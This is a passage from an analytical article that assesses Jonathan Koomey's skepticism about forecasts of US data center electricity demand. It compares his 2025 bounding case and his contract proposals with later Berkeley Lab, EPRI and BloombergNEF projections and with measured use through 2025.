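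Koomey thinks this treats a possible outcome as a law. When cars become more efficient, people drive a little more, but he says the extra driving usually cancels only 10 to 20% of the saving. Energy is also just one of the costs of computing. Suppose, for illustration, that electricity makes up 20% of the cost. Halving the electricity per computation would then lower the total cost by 10%. Electricity use would return to its old level only if that 10% price cut doubled the amount of computing.

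The example works only if nothing else gets cheaper. A new chip often does twice the work for the same price and the same power, so the total cost per computation falls by half, and a doubling in use is much easier to imagine. Koomey and colleagues accept that new technology can spread this way, but attribute it to falling costs and the technology's value rather than to energy efficiency. Koomey and Masanet say the same of AI, where demand is growing faster than efficiency because a new technology is expanding quickly. This is a fair point about causes, but utilities have to supply the electricity in either case.

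His better evidence is the period from 2010 to 2018, when computing became far more efficient and electricity use barely moved. This shows that the paradox is not inevitable, but not that AI will follow the same course. The 2025 report describes AI researchers putting all their efficiency gains into larger models, which increased electricity use. The dispute is therefore about when demand for AI will stop growing faster than efficiency. In early 2025 Koomey thought that errors in AI systems' answers, legal liability for those errors and customers' unwillingness to pay might slow demand, but he did not claim to know when.

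### The bounding case

To judge how much data centers matter, Koomey and colleagues used a bounding case, a calculation that uses an extreme value to test whether a conclusion still holds. They took the highest growth projection from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, under which data centers would use about 8% of American electricity in 2030, up from about 2% in 2020. They added that growth to a scenario from the Fifth National Climate Assessment, a federal report, in which cars, heating and industry switch rapidly to electricity. Data centers accounted for 25% of the total growth over the decade. They concluded that other sources of growth would probably be substantial even if data centers grew very fast.

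The method is sound, but one of the two weaknesses in this case is that the 25% depends on other growth being high too. The calculation assumes that growth elsewhere is three times the growth from data centers. If growth elsewhere were only a third of that assumed amount, data centers would account for half of total growth. A stricter test would have combined high growth in data centers with low growth everywhere else.

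The other is that EPRI's projection was not an upper limit even when the report came out. Two months earlier, the Berkeley Lab report, which Koomey co-wrote, had given a range that reached 12% by 2028. The lab's update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), puts even its low case for 2030 at 9.5%.

### One data center, several utilities

To connect a new project to the grid, a developer submits an application called an interconnection request. Koomey told St. John that a developer planning one data center may approach five or more utilities. If five utilities each count the project in their forecasts, together they will plan for five data centers. Levy (2025) reported for the Associated Press that by November 2025 lawmakers and regulators were asking whether utilities' forecasts included projects that no one would build.

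The fullest collection of evidence is London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), a consulting report for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group. It quotes a former Google engineering director who put requests at five to ten times the number of data centers under construction. An official at PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, said companies were pitching the same data centers in different places. Public interest groups in a federal case said PJM had no way to check for duplicates across its utilities.

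Developers file extra requests because early requests cost little and connections take years. Most utilities have no strong reason to object, since regulators let them earn a return on what they build. Some discount early-stage projects, but they have little history for estimating how many will drop out.

These are mostly statements from people in the industry, not a count of duplicates. London Economics International also tried an indirect test. It added up the data center growth that American grid operators and utilities expected from 2025 to 2030 and estimated how many chips those data centers would need. They would need 90% of the growth in the world's chip supply, though the United States accounted for less than half of world demand. If the estimate of future chip production is right, this is good evidence that the combined forecasts were too high. It can't show how much of the excess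 came from duplicates, and the GridLab guide itself treats their extent as an open question.

### Contracts in place of a long forecast

Koomey recognizes that utilities have to plan decades ahead. In line with the 2002 paper's advice to depend less on forecasts, he wants them to write contracts that limit the damage if a forecast is wrong. He told Latitude Media that utilities could make data center companies pay upfront for the equipment they need and sign take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer pays for an agreed amount of power even if it uses less. He said utilities could also set rates so that existing customers don't pay for a power plant built for a data center that closes or never opens.

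American Electric Power's Ohio utility proposed terms of this kind in 2024. For 12 years, data centers would have to pay each month for at least 85% of the power they had said they needed, and they would owe a fee if they withdrew. A company that asked for 100 megawatts and used 40 would still pay for 85. London Economics International found that minimum payments elsewhere ranged from 50% to 85% of the contracted amount, and contract lengths from one year to as many as 30 in some proposals.

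Such contracts also improve the forecast, because a developer with five requests and one real project won't sign five contracts. But developers usually sign only after the utility has studied the request and named a price and a date. Until then, the request costs the developer little and may already be in the utility's forecast. Also, if a plant takes 30 years to pay off, other customers may have to cover the remaining cost after a 12-year contract ends.

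A 2026 framework from the national association of state regulators recommends setting stronger terms for large customers and checking past forecasts against what happened, according to RMI, an energy research group that Lovins co-founded. Koomey and Craig called for similar retrospectives in 2003.

Contracts help less when a utility builds too little. A developer can put up a data center in one to three years, but a large power plant takes three to five and a major transmission line can take ten or more. A utility that waits for signed contracts may not have the power ready in time, but one that starts earlier has to rely on a forecast, and if Koomey is right, no one can predict demand more than two or three years ahead. Grid planners still make long-term forecasts. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, a 2026 paper by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, including staff of the Texas grid operator,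 describes how they produced a ten-year forecast of data center demand.

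## How his view of AI demand has held up by late 2026

Forecasts of AI's electricity use rose steeply in 2025 and 2026, but higher forecasts aren't evidence of higher use. In the only few years with actual figures so far, national electricity use has grown slowly, while data centers' share of it has grown fast.

### Electricity use since 2018

Americans used no more electricity in 2023 than in 2018. Koomey calculates from federal data that use then grew by 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025. Growth was much faster in some regions, particularly Texas and the eastern states that PJM serves. For *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association* (2026), Koomey compared four major utility areas in Ohio from 2019 to mid-2026 and found significant growth in only one, AEP Ohio's. He told the manufacturers that explosive growth is a local phenomenon.

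Data centers' own use grew much faster, rising from about 2% of American electricity use in 2020 to 4.4% in 2023. Analysts calculate these shares from equipment counts, not meter readings. In the newest estimate, Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab put data center use at 192 TWh in 2024, which was 4.7% of national use and up 14% from 2023. They estimate that it rose another 22% in 2025, to about 234 TWh, but that figure is partly a projection because they had shipment data for only the first three quarters of the year.

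National electricity use could stay flat while data centers boomed because data centers started small. They used about 76 TWh in 2018, as Data Center Dynamics reported, and 176 TWh in 2023. The country used roughly 4,000 TWh in each of those years, so the extra 100 TWh was only 2.5% of the total, and other use must have fallen by about as much. After 2023, other use grew again. The country used roughly 180 TWh more in 2025 than in 2023, and data centers accounted for about 66 TWh of the increase, a little over a third.

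So Koomey is right that national demand has not exploded. But electricity use that grows by 22% a year doubles in about three and a half years, so a utility with many data centers can face rapid growth even while national demand rises slowly.

The same figures provide an early check on the utilities' forecasts. For their 2025 report, Koomey and colleagues added up forecasts from 14 utilities and grid operators that supply about three-quarters of American electricity. From 2009 on, those forecasts had usually been too high. In 2023 the utilities raised them sharply, to 26% growth by 2033, or about 2.4% a year. National electricity use has since grown at close to that rate. Two years is too short to judge a ten-year forecast, but so far the raised forecasts have not been too high overall.

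At least one forecast has already proved too low. The research firm BloombergNEF found that American data centers had more than 47 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, 16% above its own forecast, according to Utility Dive. The largest miss was in Texas, where it had expected 7.4 GW and found 8.9 GW. Capacity is the most power that data centers are built to draw, and they use much less on average. At full power all year, 47 GW would use 412 TWh, far above Smith and colleagues' figure of 234 TWh.

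### Berkeley Lab's projections

Berkeley Lab's researchers have been projecting data centers' electricity use since 2007, and the trend changed after each of their first two reports. Arman Shehabi, who led the 2024 report, traced the history in slides posted by the Environmental Law Institute. In 2007 the question was whether use would double again by 2011, but it stayed nearly flat from 2008 to 2014. The 2016 report expected use to remain nearly flat until 2020, but by 2018 use was about a quarter higher than in 2016.

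| Report | Projection | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Nearly flat to 2020 | – |
| 2024 | 325 to 580 TWh in 2028 | 6.7% to 12% |
| 2026 update | 649 TWh in 2030 (range 521 to 843) | 11.8% (range 9.5% to 15.3%) |

Koomey co-wrote the 2024 report but not the update. He helped write one of the studies that the update is based on, which measured how much power AI servers draw.

Much of the increase between the last two reports comes from the later target year. For 2028, which both reports cover, the update's main estimate is 464 TWh, close to the middle of the 2024 report's range. The first result, 192 TWh for 2024, is at the low end of what Shehabi and colleagues had projected. Market researchers had reduced their counts of AI chips shipped in 2023 and 2024, and industry experts told the lab that servers answering users' requests were busy less of the time than it had assumed.

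### From chip shipments to terawatt-hours

The lab builds its projections from equipment. It buys market research on how many servers and AI chips manufacturers have shipped and expect to ship, and then calculates:

machines in use = last year's machines + new shipments − retirements

electricity use = machines in use × average power × 8,760 hours × overhead for cooling and power equipment

A server's average power depends on how often it is busy and how much it draws when idle. Suppose an AI server draws 8 kilowatts when working and 2 when idle. If it works 20% of the time, it averages 3.2 kilowatts. If it works 30% of the time and draws 3 kilowatts when idle, it averages 4.5, about 40% more, with no new machines installed.

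To get a range, Smith and colleagues changed a few of these inputs:

| Change to the main case | Use in 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 649 TWh |
| 15% fewer AI chips shipped | 578 TWh |
| AI chips last four years instead of five | 590 TWh |
| 15% more custom-designed AI chips | 664 TWh |
| Servers answering users are busier, and AI servers draw more power when idle | 782 TWh |
| Every input at its lowest value | 521 TWh |
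| Every input at its highest value | 843 TWh |

The last two rows set the published range. In both, every uncertainty goes the same way, which Smith and colleagues consider unlikely.

Even so, the range doesn't account for technological breakthroughs, market changes, new regulation or power shortages, because Smith and colleagues had no data to estimate them. Their cases are therefore closer to EIA's high and low cases than to the scenarios Koomey recommends, which include breaks with the past.

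The shipment figures are also less reliable than they look, because chip orders extend only six months to two years ahead and market researchers have to forecast the rest. Their recent forecasts of the number of AI chips shipped in 2030 are as low as half their earlier ones, while their forecasts of sales revenue have risen, because they now expect buyers to choose fewer, more powerful chips. The International Energy Agency used a similar method in early 2025 and projected only about 430 TWh for 2030. Smith and colleagues' main case also assumes that every custom AI chip in the world goes to the United States, which could make it too high.

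When Smith presented the 2024 report by Shehabi and colleagues at a conference, she said analysts could base a three- or four-year forecast on chip orders and buildings under construction, but that longer forecasts were much more speculative. Koomey sets a similar limit of two or three years.

### BloombergNEF's changing figure for 2035

BloombergNEF does forecast the longer term, and it has revised its figures a great deal. In April 2025 it expected American data centers to need 78 GW in 2035. It raised that to 106 GW in December and to 194 GW in July 2026. James (2026), in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*, put the total increase at about 2.5 times in 15 months. The last revision alone added 88 GW, nearly twice the capacity of all American data centers at the end of 2025.

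Marshall (2025), in *Data center boom may need 36% more power than previously thought*, described the firm's estimates as more conservative than those of the federal government and other analysts, though Utility Dive called the 106 GW figure one of the more aggressive to date. Utility Dive also noted that few analysts had attempted definite forecasts as far out as 2035, and that EIA generally publishes detailed forecasts covering only two or three years.

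BloombergNEF raised its forecast because developers had announced more and larger projects. It applies past completion rates to those plans, and Mark Daly, a co-author, told Latitude Media this could be "too generous". Most new projects come from first-time developers, equipment and labor are scarce, and New York's governor had just imposed a moratorium of up to a year. But the firm's second forecast, which starts from expected chip deliveries, is even higher, at 207 GW by 2033.

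These revisions strongly support Koomey's view that nobody can forecast 2035. The December and July figures can't both be close to correct, so the firm has published at least one bad forecast. The revisions don't show which forecast is worse, so they don't support his suspicion that high forecasts are inflated.

In *Powering the Data Center Boom*, published on November 11, 2026, BloombergNEF forecasts that data centers worldwide will use 2,354 TWh in 2035, about four times their current use and 7% of the world's electricity.

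Ohio Power's experience is better evidence for Koomey's warning about speculative requests. After the AEP utility asked data centers for minimum payments, its list of proposed projects shrank from more than 30 GW to 13 GW. Some developers may have moved elsewhere or decided to generate their own power, so the projects that left the list were not necessarily duplicates. But a forecast that counted the whole list would have been far too high for Ohio Power, even though it is the utility in Koomey's Ohio comparison where demand is growing.

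### Testing the 2025 bounding case

Koomey's own attempt at an upper limit now looks too low. The "extremely high projection" in his 2025 bounding case, about 8% of American electricity in 2030, is below the 9.5% in Smith and colleagues' lowest case.

The percentages understate the gap because they are shares of different totals. The 8% implies national use of about 5,050 TWh in 2030, while the update's figures imply about 5,500. The projection came from EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* (2024), whose fastest-growth case put data centers at 404 TWh. EPRI called that 9.1% of national use because it expected other demand to grow by only 1% a year. The update's low case is 29% higher than 404 TWh, its main case is 61% higher, and its high case is more than double.

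That comparison is between two projections, so it can't show that 404 TWh is too low, but recent use gives an early hint that it may be. EPRI's fastest case starts at 152 TWh in 2023 and grows by 15% a year, which gives about 175 TWh in 2024 and 201 TWh in 2025. Smith and colleagues' estimates for those years are 192 and about 234 TWh. Estimated use is already above the supposedly extreme path, partly because EPRI's starting figure was low. Growth would have to slow to about 11.5% a year to finish at 404 TWh.

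EPRI no longer treats 404 TWh as extreme either. *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) gives a range of about 380 to 790 TWh for 2030, which puts the top of EPRI's old range near the bottom of its new one. EPRI got the new range by counting projects. The low case includes most projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. The high case includes all the projects in both groups, plus 30% of those in early planning. Duplicate proposals could inflate a count of planned projects but not a count of chips shipped, so the similar ranges from the two methods are somewhat reassuring, although both methods depend on the industry's plans.

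The bounding case's broader conclusion, that most growth in demand would come from sources other than data centers, may still hold. Smith and colleagues calculate that data centers will account for 33% of growth in national demand from 2024 to 2030. But they take the national total from a separate forecast, which implies that all other use will grow by 926 TWh in six years, or about 154 TWh a year. In 2024 and 2025, other use grew by about 58 TWh a year. If that pace continued and data centers still reached 649 TWh, data centers would account for more than half of the growth.

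Koomey's less formal guess of about 10% in five years has done better. It is within the update's range.

### High forecasts or large errors?

Koomey calls long projections guesswork, yet he warns regulators against overestimating demand and expects the current growth to slow. These views are hard to reconcile, because if nobody can know electricity use in 2035, there is no way to know that a high forecast for that year is too high.

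Fast growth has to end eventually, so part of his expectation doesn't depend on a forecast. If data centers' electricity use kept growing by 22% a year from 234 TWh, it would match today's national use in about 14 or 15 years. That limit is too distant to help a planner, because the same growth could continue for another decade and bring data centers to about 1,700 TWh in 2035, more than 40% of what the country uses now.

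He also has a precedent, though only one, in the 2010s, when better efficiency almost stopped growth in electricity demand. So far, the efficiency gains of AI chips have not been enough to do the same. Smith and colleagues found that newer chips do more computing per unit of electricity, but that demand for computing has grown faster.

The wider record gives more reason to expect large errors than to expect forecasts that are too high. The forecasts of the 1970s, Mills's claims about the internet and most utility forecasts since 2009 were too high. Energy forecasts from the 1960s, EIA's electricity outlooks of the 1990s, Berkeley Lab's 2016 report and BloombergNEF's figure for 2025 were too low. Several of these forecasters extended a recent trend shortly before it turned, so some missed a slowdown in growth and others missed an acceleration.

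Koomey's suspicion is best supported when a utility profits from a high forecast or counts speculative requests for power. Regulators have good reason to examine such forecasts closely, but they should not assume that demand will be lower than forecast.

### Will customers pay?

In early 2025 Koomey treated customers' willingness to pay for AI as one of the main uncertainties about demand, though he did not predict that they would refuse.

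Since then, the companies that build data centers have invested heavily in the expectation that customers will pay. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta could together spend $700 billion in 2026, according to Latitude Media's report on their earnings calls. That spending reflects the demand the companies expect, so it doesn't settle whether customers will pay. If revenue falls short of their expectations, the companies could cancel later projects, and forecasts based on today's plans would then be too high.

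### The cost of forecasting too low

Planners reply to Koomey that a forecast that is too low can do as much harm as one that is too high, because data centers open faster than utilities can build the power plants and lines to supply them. Forecasters in Texas expect the state's yearly electricity use to more than double from 2025 to 2035, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026). If they are right, Texas will have to add supply equal to more than twice California's electricity use.

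Bank of America estimated that the country could need more than 230 GW of new generating capacity over five years, but that regulated utilities were likely to add about 93 GW. That gap is also a forecast and could be as wrong as any other. But some of the strain is already visible. In May 2026, North America's grid watchdog issued a rare Level 3 warning about risks from large computing loads, as Marshall reported in *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (2026).

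Delays also harm the environment. Developers who can't get a grid connection soon enough are planning their own gas plants, and BloombergNEF has counted 124 GW of them. Few are under construction, but building and running them all would add emissions equal to 10% of the American power sector's 2025 total. Some would probably keep running after the grid connection arrived.

If a forecast is too high and a utility builds for data centers that never open, its other customers will probably pay, as London Economics International warned. Utilities have already raised their five-year spending plans by 20% in a year. Whether a forecast is more likely to be too high or too low depends on the place. Utilities have more reason to worry about building too much in the three Ohio areas without significant growth, and about building too little in Texas, where BloombergNEF's forecast fell furthest short.

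### Who paid for the research

Koomey also disclosed funding from Berkeley Lab and from Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, besides the money from Nvidia for the 2025 report and from Amazon, Microsoft and AMD for other work. Amazon's cloud business later funded a paper in which Koomey and his co-author compared data center companies' water use. They found that Amazon and Meta used the least water per unit of electricity consumed by computing. They acknowledged the funding in the paper and stated that they had full editorial independence.

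The 2002 paper recommends comparing projections from groups with different sponsors, so by that standard readers should not rely on the Nvidia-funded 2025 report alone. The lowest 2030 case in Berkeley Lab's update, which the Department of Energy supported, is well above the figure that Koomey and his colleagues called extremely high in the 2025 report. Nvidia's funding is a weak explanation for the difference, because they took that figure from EPRI, which had published it nine months earlier. London Economics International, working for an environmental group with no stake in selling chips, shared Koomey's view that forecasts of data center demand tend to be too high.
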